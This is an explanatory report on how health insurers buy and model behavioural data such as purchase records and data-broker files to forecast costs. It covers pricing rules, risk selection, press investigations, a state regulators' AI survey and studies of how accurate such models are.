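# Health insurers and behavioural data: how purchase records and digital traces are used to price or select risk

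## How health insurers set premiums and why they predict costs

Health insurers collect premiums before they know what their customers' medical care will cost, so they have to forecast it. They usually base the forecast on age, past illness and past medical bills. They can also buy or collect behavioural data, which records what people do outside medical care, such as what they buy, which websites they visit, where they travel and whether they pay their bills on time. Much of this data comes from data brokers, which gather personal data from many sources and sell it, or sell scores built from it. In some markets, insurers can use the forecast to raise a person's premium or refuse to cover them. Where the law fixes the price, the forecast is useful for other reasons.

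### Pools, premiums and underwriting

People who buy health insurance pay a premium to transfer part of the risk of future medical bills to an insurer. *Private Health Insurance*, a primer for the US Congress (Forsberg, Rosso and Fernandez, 2023), explains that insurers spend the largest share of premium revenue on claims, the bills that hospitals, doctors and pharmacies submit. Insurers also pay for administration and taxes. They keep what is left as profit, or make a loss if their expenses exceed their revenue.

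An insurer sets the premium by combining the expected costs of many people in a risk pool. In an invented pool of 100 people, 90 will each need $2,000 of care in the coming year and 10 will each need $42,000. The total is $600,000, so the average premium, before administration and profit, is $6,000. The 10 people who need the most care account for 70% of the total. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, the professional body for the people who calculate premiums, a small share of consumers also accounts for a large share of actual health spending. A bigger pool makes the total easier to predict, but it lowers the premium only if the newcomers are healthier than average.

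Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to cover a person or group, at what price and on what terms. If an insurer could underwrite each person freely and tell the two kinds of customer apart, it would charge the healthy $2,000 and the sick $42,000. Few sick people could pay that much, and the insurer might refuse to cover them. Community rating prohibits these separate prices and requires the same premium for everyone in the market, $6,000 in the example, apart from a few permitted adjustments for factors such as age.

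Experience rating falls between these two. The insurer sets a group's premium from that group's own past or predicted costs. Suppose the 100 people work for two firms with 50 staff each. The first employs 49 healthy people and one sick person, and the second employs 41 healthy people and nine sick people. Under experience rating, the premium is $2,800 per worker at the first firm and $9,200 at the second. Workers still share costs within each firm but no longer across the two, and a healthy worker at the second firm helps to pay for nine sick colleagues.

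Until 2014 most US states allowed insurers to price or refuse people according to their health. *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act; Health Insurance Market Rules; Rate Review* (2012), a proposed rule in the Federal Register, reported that insurers could deny individual coverage to people with current or past medical problems in 45 states. Insurers could set premiums by health status for individuals in 43 states and for small employers in 38.

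### Selection by customers and by insurers

Community rating protects sick people but gives healthy people a reason to leave. Someone who expects $2,000 of care may decline to pay $6,000 for cover. If 45 of the 90 healthy people drop out, the remaining 55 people cost $510,000 and the average premium rises to about $9,270. If 30 more leave, the remaining 25 cost an average of $18,000 each. Economists and actuaries use the term adverse selection when a plan or market attracts a disproportionate share of people with high costs, and repeated rounds of it produce a premium spiral.

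The US individual market went through a milder version in 2026. Extra federal subsidies expired at the end of 2025, which raised what many customers paid. Enrolment fell 5% to 23.1 million, according to the trade publication Becker's, in *CMS finalizes ACA marketplace overhaul for 2027* (2026), and the people who stayed were older and sicker as a group. Some of the healthier customers moved to cheaper plans instead of leaving. The decline began with a subsidy cut rather than within the pool, but the pattern of who left fits adverse selection.

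Insurers can also practise risk selection, which means trying to attract customers who will be profitable and avoid those who will not. Suppose two insurers split the invented pool the way the two employers did, and every customer pays the community rate of $6,000. Each insurer collects $300,000. The insurer with one sick customer pays out $140,000 and keeps $160,000. The other, with nine, pays out $460,000 and loses $160,000. The whole difference comes from who signed up, not from better care or lower office costs. An insurer can influence who signs up through its advertising, its choice of hospitals or the drugs it covers.

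Regulators respond with risk adjustment, which moves money from insurers with healthier members to insurers with sicker ones. *Strategies to Achieve Market Stability in the Individual Health Insurance Market* (American Academy of Actuaries, 2025) includes it among the basic supports of the US individual market because it reduces the incentive to avoid costly people. The calculation starts from each person's risk score, which is their predicted health costs divided by the average. In the example, each sick person has a score of 7 ($42,000 divided by $6,000) and each healthy person has a score of one third. If payments follow the scores exactly, the first insurer pays the second $160,000, and neither gains from the mix of its customers.

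Real formulas predict less well. If the official formula gives sick customers a score of 6.4 and healthy customers a score of 0.4, the average is still 1 and total payments still match total costs. After the transfers, however, an insurer receives $38,400 for a sick customer who costs $42,000, and so loses $3,600. It receives $2,400 for a healthy customer who costs $2,000, and so gains $400. An error in the opposite direction would make sick customers the profitable ones. Either way, an insurer that can predict costs better than the formula can tell which customers would be profitable to attract. US formulas rely mainly on age, sex and recorded diagnoses, so other information, including behavioural data, could in principle give an insurer that advantage.

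### What counts as behavioural data

Behavioural data include records of purchases, web browsing, media use, movement and bill payment, and any traits a company infers from them. The term excludes medical records, which clinicians create during treatment, and claims data, the coded bills from which an insurer learns its members' diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. Genetic data come from tests of a person's DNA or from the illnesses of relatives. Credit data are the files on borrowing and repayment that credit bureaus keep for lenders.

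An insurer's claims files contain nothing about a person who has never been its customer, and very little about a member who never sees a doctor. Shops, phone companies and websites hold records on both kinds of people.

Some cases are borderline. If a pharmacy customer collects a prescription and buys nicotine gum on a loyalty card, the prescription produces a claim, but the gum produces a purchase record, which is behavioural data even though it hints at a health problem. The step counts a fitness tracker keeps for its owner are also behavioural data, but its heart readings become part of a medical record once a doctor copies them into a patient's chart. A broker's note that a household pays its phone bill late is behavioural data, although the same late payment counts as credit data if it appears in a credit bureau's file. A broker's guess from someone's shopping that they have diabetes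 is behavioural data, however accurate, while a diagnosis in a chart is medical information. Protection under US privacy law often depends more on who holds a record than on what it reveals, so two equally sensitive facts can be protected quite differently.

### Where health can affect the price in the United States

Americans buy health coverage in several markets with different rules. The table shows whether insurers in each market may consider a person's health when setting prices or deciding whether to offer coverage.

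| Market | Can health change the price? | Can health lead to refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual and small-group plans under the Affordable Care Act | No | No |
| Insurance bought by large employers | Yes, for the group as a whole | No |
| Employers that pay claims themselves and buy stop-loss insurance | Yes, through the employer's stop-loss premium | A stop-loss insurer may refuse the employer |
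| Short-term plans | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare Advantage | Not for the member; it changes what the government pays the insurer | No, with narrow exceptions |

The 2010 Affordable Care Act (ACA) put individual and small-group insurance under a form of community rating from January 2014. Insurers may vary premiums by age, tobacco use, family size and geography, according to *Market Rating Reforms*, a page from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). They may charge the oldest adults up to three times as much as the youngest adults, and tobacco users up to one and a half times as much as non-users. An older smoker can therefore face a premium up to four and a half times that of a young non-smoker in the same area. States may set tighter limits. CMS says a small employer generally has 1 to 50 employees, though states may extend the category to larger firms.

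Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fair health insurance premiums* (2020), the rate for a given plan may vary "only" by the listed factors. Tobacco use is the only behaviour on the list. Insurers therefore may not price an individual on shopping records, location histories or anything else not listed, whether or not regulators foresaw its use. The final rule in the Federal Register also requires insurers to accept every individual or employer who applies, so they may not refuse applicants because they predict high costs.

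Insurers in this market still forecast costs, but for their customers as a group. The ACA requires each insurer to combine all its individual-market customers in a state when it sets prices, so it needs to predict their average cost. A forecast about one person cannot change that person's premium, but it could help the insurer decide whom to market to or whom to call about a missed check-up.

The ACA's rating limits would apply to large employers only in a state that opened its insurance exchange, the official marketplace for ACA plans, to them. States have had this option since 2017, according to CMS. In other states, insurers can use experience rating, so a workforce with expensive illnesses can push up the price for the whole firm. Federal law separately bars an employer's plan from charging one worker more than a similar colleague because of poor health, though the plan may offer certain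 rewards through wellness programmes.

Many employers self-fund their workers' health plans, paying the medical bills themselves and often hiring an insurer only to run the plan. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found in its *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* that 71% of workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans. The share is 85% at firms with 200 or more workers and 25% at smaller ones. Forsberg and colleagues point out that state insurance rules generally do not apply to these plans. One premature birth or one cancer can leave a self-funded employer with ruinous bills, so many buy stop-loss insurance, which reimburses costs above a set amount. The stop-loss insurer covers the employer, and can base the employer's premium on the predicted health of the staff. Small firms face the same kind of pricing in level-funded plans, which combine fixed monthly payments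 with stop-loss cover. KFF found that these plans enrol 38% of covered workers at firms with 10 to 199 employees.

Short-term plans, designed for people who are temporarily without cover, such as those between jobs, come closest to the market before 2014. Federal law does not treat them as individual health insurance, so they are generally exempt from the ACA's rules for that market, as the U.S. Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury confirmed in a 2025 statement. Insurers may decline applicants or exclude existing illnesses, and may base premiums on health, sex and age without any federal limit. Long, Lee and Cervantes (2025) reviewed about 200 such plans from nine large insurers in the 36 states where they were on sale, in *Examining Short-Term Limited-Duration Health Plans*. Insurers were likely to decline applicants who were pregnant or had cancer or obesity.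 In ten large cities, the cheapest plan cost a 40-year-old woman 6% to 19% more than a man of the same age.

Many of the cheapest plans in that study cost two-thirds or less of the price of the cheapest unsubsidised ACA plan nearby, partly because they cover less and partly because they exclude people who are already ill. When healthy customers move to such plans, the ACA pool becomes sicker. Risk adjustment cannot offset this, because it transfers money within a pool and short-term plans are outside it. Long and colleagues found no current or comprehensive count of enrolment in short-term plans, so they relied on a congressional estimate that about 3 million people had one at some point in 2019. The plans are still sold, and KFF's *Examining Short-Term Limited-Duration Health Plans in 2026* (2026), from December, again describes cover that insurers can deny or restrict for people with existing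 conditions.

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Under Medicare Advantage, the government contracts with private insurers to provide Medicare benefits. An insurer charges all members of a plan in the same area the same premium, whatever their health. Most of its revenue comes from the government, which pays a monthly amount for each member that rises with the member's risk score. The insurer gains from members whose care costs less than their scores predict. Predicting costs is therefore central to the business, even though the predictions do not change members' premiums.

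### Countries with statutory community rating

The Netherlands and Switzerland rely on competing insurers for basic health cover, and both require those insurers to accept every applicant. A Dutch insurer must charge all adults the same premium for the same policy, while Swiss premiums may vary by region and broad age group but not by health. Even an insurer that predicted a customer's costs perfectly could not use the prediction to set that customer's premium. It could profit from the prediction only by influencing who joined, which is why both countries move money between insurers according to their members' health and why regulators worry more about selection than about personal pricing. Insurers in both countries have more freedom over whom they accept for supplementary policies, which cover extras such as dental care.

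### Four uses of a prediction

An insurer can use the same forecast for different purposes. Suppose it has a score, built partly from behavioural data, that marks certain people as likely to need hospital care next year. A nurse might use the score to decide which members to telephone (outreach). An underwriter might use it to raise an employer's premium (pricing). A marketing team might aim advertisements at people with low scores (selection), which changes nobody's premium but makes sick people less likely to hear of the plan. Insurers may also reward customers for being tracked, offering a discount or a gift to those who agree to share data such as step counts. A law that forbids one of these four practices may not restrict the other three, and proof that an insurer engages in one does not show that it engages in the others.

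## What insurers collect and what they say they use it for

Health insurers seldom publish lists of the behavioural data they buy. Outsiders learn about the purchases from reporters, vendors' sales material, company statements and a large survey by state regulators. These sources vary in strength. A practice is documented if records or outside investigators confirm it, admitted if the company involved confirms it, only advertised if a seller says its product can do it, and only alleged if a critic or former employee describes it without confirmation.

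Several insurers have admitted buying behavioural data, and they say they use it for outreach. The evidence about pricing is weaker, and much of it comes from firms that sell data or advice to insurers.

### Early reports, 2010 to 2014

The Wall Street Journal's *Insurers Test Data Profiles To Identify Risky Clients* (2010) was about life insurers. One of them, Aviva, examined data on about 60,000 applicants to assess their risk of high blood pressure, depression and other conditions. Data companies held files on most American consumers that covered their online shopping, magazine subscriptions and leisure activities. According to an extract that the privacy blogger Dissent (2010) posted, some insurers wanted to know whether such files could reveal nearly as much as blood and urine tests. Life insurers routinely price applicants on their health, so Aviva's trial is not evidence of what health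 insurers did.

Evidence about health insurance appeared a year later. In *Predictive Modeling with Consumer Data*, Draaghtel (2011), an actuary at the consulting firm Milliman, wrote that the firm had built models from consumer data and helped clients implement them "for underwriting purposes". The admission is firsthand, but Draaghtel named no client and no premium that changed as a result. At the time, most states still let insurers base individuals' premiums on their health.

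According to the article, vendors had some data on about 95% of US households and charged buyers three to ten cents per household for a standard set. Some of the data came from consumer surveys and product registration cards. Vendors inferred other items, such as an interest in golf from repeated purchases at a golf shop, and used statistical models to estimate household income. They filled gaps with averages for the neighbourhood or state. The files buyers received did not contain credit scores or purchase details, such as how often someone bought fast food or tobacco.

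Milliman scored the household of Ruth Ann Woodley, an actuary at another firm who had volunteered. Most of the entries about her personally were blank, and her file and her husband's listed quite different values for the same home. Milliman's model still gave each of them a "lifestyle score" of 1.05, predicting that each would cost 5% more than average for their age and sex. Most of the items used for the score described their area or state rather than the couple.

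Draaghtel expected the ACA to end this kind of underwriting and proposed using the models for marketing instead. An insurer could find the illnesses it treated more cheaply than its rivals did, then look for people likely to have them. Under risk adjustment, these customers might be more profitable than healthy ones.

Insurers themselves soon began to describe the data they bought. In 2013, The Wall Street Journal's *How the Insurer Knows You Just Stocked Up on Ice Cream* reported that Blue Cross and Blue Shield of North Carolina had begun buying spending data on more than 3 million people in its employer plans. If a member bought plus-size clothing, the insurer could flag possible obesity and call or write to offer help with weight loss. Daryl Wansink, the insurer's director of health economics, defended the practice by saying that everybody used such databases to sell things, and that the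 insurer was "trying to sell you something that can get you healthier". Deborah Peel of the campaign group Patient Privacy Rights warned that employers might draw their own conclusions about what staff bought.

*When a Health Plan Knows How You Shop* (The New York Times, 2014) reported that the insurance arm of UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group, made a similar purchase. According to a reprint in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the details UPMC added to its forecasts included household income, education, marital status, race or ethnicity, and the number of children and cars. Acxiom, a marketing data company, supplied some of the data. UPMC's analysts found that mail-order shoppers and internet users were more likely than some other members to use more emergency care.

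PYMNTS's *Online Shopping A Health Risk?* quotes an interview in which Pamela Peele, UPMC's chief analytics officer, said the data helped to improve predictions and "allocate our clinical resources". Mount Sinai's *When a Healthcare Plan Knows How You Shop* reports that UPMC had admitted buying and analysing the data but had not yet acted on the household correlations, and that no member's care or premium had changed as a result.

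### The ProPublica and NPR investigation

In July 2018 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of insurers' data purchases, part of a joint project with the public broadcaster NPR. The reporter questioned vendors at an industry conference in San Diego and interviewed a former insurance analyst.

The analyst, Erin Kaufman, had worked at Aetna, one of the largest US health insurers. Kaufman said the company had obtained a broker's data on millions of Americans, with hundreds of details about each person, including whether they owned guns, subscribed to magazines, cycled or ran marathons. Aetna's data team merged these with records on its own members to see how hobbies related to medical costs. "No one gave anyone permission to do this," Kaufman said.

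Aetna confirmed that it used consumer marketing information to supplement its medical and claims records, but the description of what that information contained comes from Kaufman's account. Aetna said the combined data helped it predict repeat emergency visits and hospital admissions and contact the members at risk. It denied using the data for pricing or underwriting.

LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data broker, advertised health scores built from 442 non-medical attributes. It drew on more than 78 billion records, including criminal records, bankruptcies, property records and measures of neighbourhood safety. The scores predicted health risks and costs in eight areas, such as emergency visits, spending on medicines and motivation to stay healthy. LexisNexis said it had checked the scores against insurance claims, but it did not share its methods or publish the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

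Optum, a data and health services company owned by UnitedHealth Group, advertised a collection of diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, costs and socioeconomic data on 150 million Americans, going back to 1993. Its marketing material described linking people's medical outcomes and costs to their education, net worth, family structure and race. An Optum spokesman said that the socioeconomic data did not identify individuals and that the company did not use it to price health plans.

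In 2016 Optum had also applied to patent a way to collect social media posts and link them to medical and payment records. The spokesman said the application did not lead to anything, but Optum's marketing material in 2018 still described combining claims and clinical information with social media interactions. ProPublica did not establish that any insurer had used such combined data.

Kevin Ruane, a consulting scientist at IBM Watson Health, described using survey results to help insurers assess places where they might sell plans. IBM surveyed 80,000 Americans a year about matters such as money problems, trust in doctors and ownership of fitness trackers, then analysed hundreds of neighbouring households together. This use involved neither outreach nor an individual's premium, and the data described areas rather than particular customers, but Ruane's account is a vendor's admission that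 insurers consulted behavioural data when choosing markets.

LexisNexis told ProPublica that three federal laws prevented clients from using its scores in pricing. Privacy experts disagreed, and the company backed away from the claim when the reporter pointed out that the laws did not seem to apply. LexisNexis then said that its contracts prohibited the practice, but declined to provide one. Aetna's and Optum's denials, as ProPublica reported them, covered pricing and did not mention marketing.

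Milliman had announced that it was using the LexisNexis scores. The reporter asked Marcos Dachary, who worked in business development at the firm, whether it used them to price health plans. "There could be an opportunity," Dachary replied. An insurer might use the scores to raise premiums or revise its contracts with doctors and hospitals. Dachary said it was too early to tell whether the scores would be useful for pricing, and acknowledged that insurers could use them to discriminate.

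ProPublica reported that a company was testing the scores as a pricing tool, but found no proven case of an insurer setting rates this way. Dachary, a research scientist at one company, said only, "I can't say it hasn't happened." Draaghtel's article gives some reason to think it had happened, at least before the ACA, because Milliman had already built underwriting models from other consumer data. Dachary was talking about a newer product in a market with stricter rules.

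Axios' *Why health insurers are paying to access personal data*, a reply published a day later, argued that insurers had almost no market where they could use such data to charge more. It said the exception would be short-term plans, which the federal government was then expanding. Its claim about pricing is correct for individual premiums in most health plans, but it overlooks large employers and stop-loss insurance, where insurers may price a whole workforce by its predicted costs.

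### What insurers told regulators

The broadest evidence comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators. Sixteen states used their legal powers to require large insurers and those with a significant market share to answer the survey reported in NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. The states sent out the questions in October 2024 and asked for replies by 22 January 2025. Of the 93 responding companies, 78 (84%) used artificial intelligence (AI). The survey defined AI broadly, including some standard statistical methods that actuaries have used for decades.

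The survey covered insurers' use of AI rather than purchased data, and an insurer could use AI to analyse only its own claims files. The question closest to behavioural data in pricing was about social determinants of health, which are conditions such as income, education and housing that affect people's health. NAIC asked whether companies used, planned to use or were exploring AI to develop this and other rating factors, which are the components of a premium. It also asked how far each project had progressed, with "in production" meaning in actual use rather than in research or testing.

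The table shows how many insurers reported each use of AI, out of 76 in the individual market and 65 or 66 in the small-group market, depending on the question.

| Use of AI | Individual: using, planning or exploring | Individual: in production | Small-group: using, planning or exploring | Small-group: in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social determinants as a rating factor | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
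| Wearable devices | 22 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Disease management programmes | 46 | 29 | 31 | 23 |
| Targeted online advertising | 33 | 18 | 24 | 11 |
| Choosing who receives mail or phone advertising | 30 | 14 | 15 | 11 |
| Identifying potential customer groups | 31 | 24 | 27 | 17 |

Among 64 large-group insurers, 4 used, planned or explored social determinants as an AI rating factor, but none reported having it in production. Insurers showed more interest in applying AI to conventional information. In the individual market, 11 reported it for claims history and 17 for forecasting changes in costs and use of care.

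Among individual-market insurers, 29% were interested in wearable devices such as fitness trackers, but all of their projects were still in research or early testing. Targeted online advertising interested 43% of these insurers, and 18 companies already had it in production. One respondent said it worked with social media companies that used AI to deliver the advertisements.

Some companies also named their marketing models. NAIC recorded one list for two individual-market and five small-group insurers. It includes models of who is likely to buy an ACA plan and who is likely to leave one, as well as models for lung cancer, breast cancer and emergency visits. An insurer could use disease predictions to avoid costly customers or to remind existing members about cancer screening. The names do not show which of these the companies did, or whether the models used purchased data.

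### How far the survey can be trusted

The companies described their own practices, and the states agreed not to use the answers to judge whether the companies were obeying the law, which gave them less reason to hide a practice. The published results still contain contradictions, and the most important ones concern pricing.

The detailed tables show no AI rating factor in production in any of the three main markets, but another table counts 22 responses reporting AI already in production for "product pricing and plan design". Plan design may explain part of the difference. Eight individual-market insurers, seven small-group insurers and seven large-group insurers had AI in production to design plans for particular groups of customers, though some companies probably appear in more than one count.

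The names of some pricing models suggest that insurers use them for more than plan design. Insurers listed a "Company Renewal Model", "Company New Business Models" and a "High-Cost Claimant Model" among those in use for pricing and plan design. Insurers quote employers a price for new business and at renewal, so these models may influence premiums, perhaps because the people who prepare the quotes consult them. Nothing in the names indicates that the models use behavioural data, and the same lists include models for Medicare Advantage, which the survey did not cover.

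The table of progress is also incomplete. It gives a stage for only 33 of the 77 "yes" answers that individual-market insurers gave about particular rating factors, and for 35 of the 85 for large groups. Some of the projects with no reported stage could therefore be in production, even though the production column shows zeros. The figure for social determinants is more reliable in the individual market, where all three "yes" answers are listed as research. In each of the other two markets, one of the four "yes" answers has no recorded stage.

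The small-group figures are even less reliable. Their table of progress on rating factors matches the individual-market table in every cell, even though insurers in the two markets answered the preceding question differently. NAIC's staff may have copied one table in place of the other. The report also lists 38 "yes" and 48 "no" answers to a question about AI in individual-market rates, a total of 86 answers in a market with 76 insurers.

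The executive summary also counts insurers that were only considering AI as users of it. It says that about 4% of health insurers "are using" AI to detect smoking, but that figure comes from three individual-market insurers that were using, planning or exploring it, and none had it in production.

The survey excluded scorecards and fixed tables that assign people to risk classes, so an insurer that used such a table to convert a broker's score into a price might not have reported it. It also excluded short-term plans and did not cover stop-loss insurance. The survey therefore provides little information about the markets where insurers have the most freedom to use a prediction about someone's health.

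The NAIC asked small-group insurers whether they used AI to identify employers that might suit self-funding or stop-loss arrangements. Eighteen said they were using, planning or exploring it, and nine had it in production. Health-based pricing is allowed in this market, but the question did not cover how anyone set premiums for the employers identified. At least one respondent named Gradient AI, a company that sells underwriting software for group health insurance, but did not explain how it used the product.

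### What consumers are told and what they can correct

The NAIC asked companies about data not covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that gives people rights over credit reports and similar files. Of 84 companies, 30 said consumers knew what such data the company collected for pricing and plan design, and when and how it was used, while 54 said consumers did not. For sales and marketing, the figures were 28 and 56.

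Companies that used such data were asked in a follow-up question whether consumers could correct it. For pricing and plan design, 37 said yes, and for sales and marketing, 38 did. Four said no in each case. About 90% of those that answered said consumers could correct the data, but roughly half of the 84 companies gave no answer.

If 37 companies let consumers correct pricing data but only 30 tell them about the data, at least seven offer corrections to people they have not told. For marketing data, at least ten do. In its conclusions, the NAIC acknowledges that some consumers may not know that companies are using their data, and calls transparency a priority.

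These answers do not show how many insurers buy behavioural data. The category is wide enough to include an insurer's own records, and some companies may have answered "no" because they had nothing to disclose. Most companies also gave the same answer for every part of their business, from fraud detection to marketing, which suggests they were describing a general privacy notice.

The ProPublica reporter tried to find out what one broker, LexisNexis, held, and received a 182-page file. It had details from the previous 25 years, including old telephone numbers and home addresses going back to childhood. Each address had a space to mark it as "high risk". The file contained no health scores. LexisNexis said that if it had calculated any, it had done so for the reporter's insurer and could not release them.

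### Evidence from 2026

The NAIC survey remains a standard reference. KLRD's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), which the Kansas legislature's research office prepared for lawmakers, uses it to describe how health insurers use AI. Since March 2026, twelve states have been piloting a closer form of inspection, NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool, according to Recamara (2026), in *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight*.

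A newer industry index concerns internal controls rather than premiums. *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that 60% of the organisations had employees using AI tools that their employer had not approved ("shadow" AI).

Insurers' public statements in 2026 have mostly been about cutting costs. Ross (2026) reported in *In a financial pinch, major health insurers are turning to AI* that UnitedHealth Group pledged to rely heavily on AI to save $1 billion during the year. Executives at nearly every major health insurer told financial analysts that using AI in coverage decisions would save money, according to KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*. The article also describes class actions accusing insurers of using AI to wrongfully withhold treatment. These cases concern what an insurer pays for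 after someone has joined, not the price of joining.

*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*, a policy brief from Stanford HAI, lists pricing and marketing among the tasks that AI tools can support. The list does not show that insurers feed purchased data into these tools.

In October 2026 the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, a group critical of the industry, published a white paper on insurers' AI. Madley and Wolf (2026) announced its findings in *New Report*. They highlighted that Palantir, a data analysis company, has previously undisclosed connections with major insurers and a role in WISeR, a Medicare pilot programme that tests AI in deciding whether to approve certain treatments. Those connections could matter for pricing too, but the findings do not establish that insurers use behavioural data to set premiums.

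### Outreach to patients

Insurers most readily describe using the data for outreach, which can help people. Suppose a woman leaves hospital after treatment for heart failure. Her insurer's claims files show the hospital stay and her prescriptions, but not that she lives alone, has no car and has fallen behind on her bills, which a data broker's file might show. A model that combines the two could identify her as likely to miss her follow-up appointment. A nurse could then telephone her, arrange transport and help her apply for cheaper medicine, which might prevent a second emergency and save the insurer another hospital bill.

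Insurers also run such programmes without purchased data. According to a passage quoted by Mount Sinai, UPMC used more traditional records to find people with severe asthma whose doctors had not prescribed inhalers, and tried to arrange better care before they had an attack. One company told the NAIC that it used AI to predict attempted suicide, uncontrolled diabetes and loneliness, and that care managers then contacted the people at high risk.

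Insurers have a financial reason to do this work even when they cannot change a member's premium, because they keep some of the savings from preventing an expensive illness. This makes the stated purpose plausible, and the admissions by Aetna and Blue Cross and Blue Shield of North Carolina support it. Privacy advocates object to the method rather than the aim. According to the trade publication Fierce Healthcare, which was summarising another article, they complain that insurers use highly personal information without informed consent and with little accountability. A member who never knew that the insurer was looking at clothing purchases may not welcome a call about weight loss.

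An insurer can also use predictions to decide whom not to help. The analytics firm GNS had helped a company that managed pharmacy benefits for Regence, an insurer in the north-western United States, decide how to approach patients who skipped their pills. GNS's chief executive, Colin Hill, told the health news site STAT in 2015 that an insurer could use the algorithm to avoid wasting time and money on certain patients and spend its resources on others (the article is quoted by McCanne, a physician and critic of private insurers). This may be a sensible use of a small team of nurses, but a patient whom the model wrongly marks as a poor prospect gets no call.

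## How well purchases and digital traces predict illness and cost

Behavioural data can help predict who will fall ill, die or need expensive care, especially when an insurer knows little about a person beyond age and sex. It adds much less once the insurer has medical records. One of the largest tests involved predicting deaths, which is a different task from predicting health spending, and most of the people in it had applied for life insurance. Even when a score is fairly accurate, most of the people it marks as costly do not turn out to be.

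### How a score is built

An insurer, or a consultant working for it, starts with people whose medical costs it already knows, usually its own past members. It sends their names and addresses to a data broker, which looks for matching people or households in its files. In 2011, Draaghtel described this as the usual method, with the buyer choosing which data items to buy. The hit rate is the share of people for whom the broker finds any data.

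The analyst then joins each broker file to an outcome, such as the person's insurance claims over the following year or their death. *Hospitalization and Credit Scores Among Medicaid Beneficiaries in Louisiana* similarly joined claims from the state's Medicaid programme, which is public insurance for people on low incomes, to anonymised files from a national credit bureau. In an insurer's data, a joined record might show a 52-year-old homeowner who moved two years ago, shops by mail order and had $9,400 of medical bills the next year.

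Next the analyst trains a model on most of the joined records, which means a computer program searches them for combinations of traits that go with high costs. Many of these models consist of decision trees. A tree splits people into groups by a series of questions, such as whether someone is over 60 and then whether they have moved recently, and gives everyone in a final group the same prediction. In gradient boosting, the program builds many small trees in turn and fits each new one to the errors left by the earlier trees.

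The analyst keeps the remaining people out of training and tests the model on them. Without this step, chance patterns would make the model look better than it is. For example, if the only three boat owners in the training records all had heart attacks, the model might predict heart attacks for other boat owners. Testing it on held-out boat owners who are healthy would reveal the error. But the held-out people usually come from the same places and period as the people in the training records, so the test does not show how well the model would perform in another state or five years later.

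A model can predict a person's total cost directly or one disease at a time. Gau, France and colleagues (2013), in *Predictive Modeling in Post-reform Marketplace*, tried both. Most of them worked for the insurer Florida Blue. In the disease-by-disease version, they estimated the chance that a person had each of five kinds of illness, including diabetes and cardiovascular disease, and multiplied it by what that illness would cost. They treated all other conditions as a sixth category and added up the results:

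expected cost = (chance of illness 1 × its cost) + (chance of illness 2 × its cost) + … + (chance of other conditions × their cost)

A 10% chance of diabetes costing $8,000 a year would add $800 to the predicted annual cost, as would a 4% chance of heart disease costing $20,000. Draaghtel reported that estimating costs disease by disease in this way was much more accurate than modelling total costs in one step.

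### How to read the accuracy figures

Researchers often report a model's accuracy as the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome, such as a hospital stay, than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Suppose two people who went into hospital had scores of 90 and 40, and three who stayed out had scores of 60, 30 and 10. Matching each hospital patient with each person who stayed out gives six pairs. The patient has the higher score in five of them, all except 40 against 60, so the AUC is five sixths, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

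A model's AUC depends heavily on who is in the test and what the model predicts. In a group that includes both 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds, age alone ranks people by risk of death quite well. It ranks them less well by medical cost, because young people also have babies, accidents and chronic illnesses. Comparing an AUC for death with an AUC for cost is therefore misleading. A more useful measure is how much a model improves when analysts add behavioural data to the information they already had.

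### Milliman's test on 21 million people

*On the use of consumer data in predicting mortality risk* (Glab and Niemerg, 2023), a Milliman study, used records on about 21 million people from 2016 to 2020, more than 342,000 of whom died. The consumer data covered lifestyle interests, signs of purchases such as a house or car, some financial details and family circumstances. Glab and Niemerg trained gradient-boosted models on 75% of the people and reported results for a separate 15%.

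Every model in the table also used age and sex. The last column covers only people for whom all four kinds of data were available.

| Data added to age and sex | Hit rate | AUC, everyone with a match | AUC, people with all four kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.791 | 0.785 |
| Consumer | 72% | 0.856 | 0.865 |
| Credit | 94% | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Prescriptions | 78% | 0.864 | 0.837 |
| Medical | 77% | 0.878 | 0.878 |
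| Prescriptions, medical and credit | 98% | 0.884 | 0.892 |
| Prescriptions, medical, credit and consumer | 98% | 0.892 | 0.903 |

The last column gives the fairer comparison, because every model was evaluated on the same 1.6 million people. Adding consumer data to age and sex raised the AUC from 0.785 to 0.865. Given one person who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the person who died about 87 times in 100 instead of 79. Consumer data outperformed prescription records for these people, but prescription records did slightly better among everyone with a match.

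Consumer data added far less to a model that already had medical, prescription and credit data, raising the AUC only from 0.892 to 0.903. Glab and Niemerg also report that it increased the number of people the model covered by roughly 5%, but by their own counts the increase was only 0.3%, from 3,101,726 to 3,111,346. If health costs follow the same pattern, an insurer would learn much more from consumer data about strangers than about members whose claims it already holds.

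A person's risk of dying may be a poor guide to their medical costs. Someone with severe arthritis may need years of expensive care while being in little danger of dying, and someone who dies suddenly may cost a health insurer almost nothing. The people in the study were also mostly life-insurance applicants and were older than the US population as a whole.

The broker data had no records for 28% of the people studied. These unmatched people died at 126% of the rate expected from a national mortality table, compared with 93% for those with a match, so absence from the data was a sign of higher risk. The match rate was lowest among the young, at 53% for people aged 18 to 29 compared with 84% for those aged 70 and over, perhaps because people leave more traces as they buy homes and raise families.

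Few of the strongest predictors were purchases. After age, the strongest in the model with consumer data were the date of a bankruptcy filing, estimated household income and a vendor's guess about the person's appetite for investment risk, in that order. Whether someone used a wearable device to manage their health ranked seventh, and fifth in the model with all four kinds of data. This item records only whether a person used a device, not the steps or heartbeats it measures, and its rank does not show whether users were more or less likely to die.

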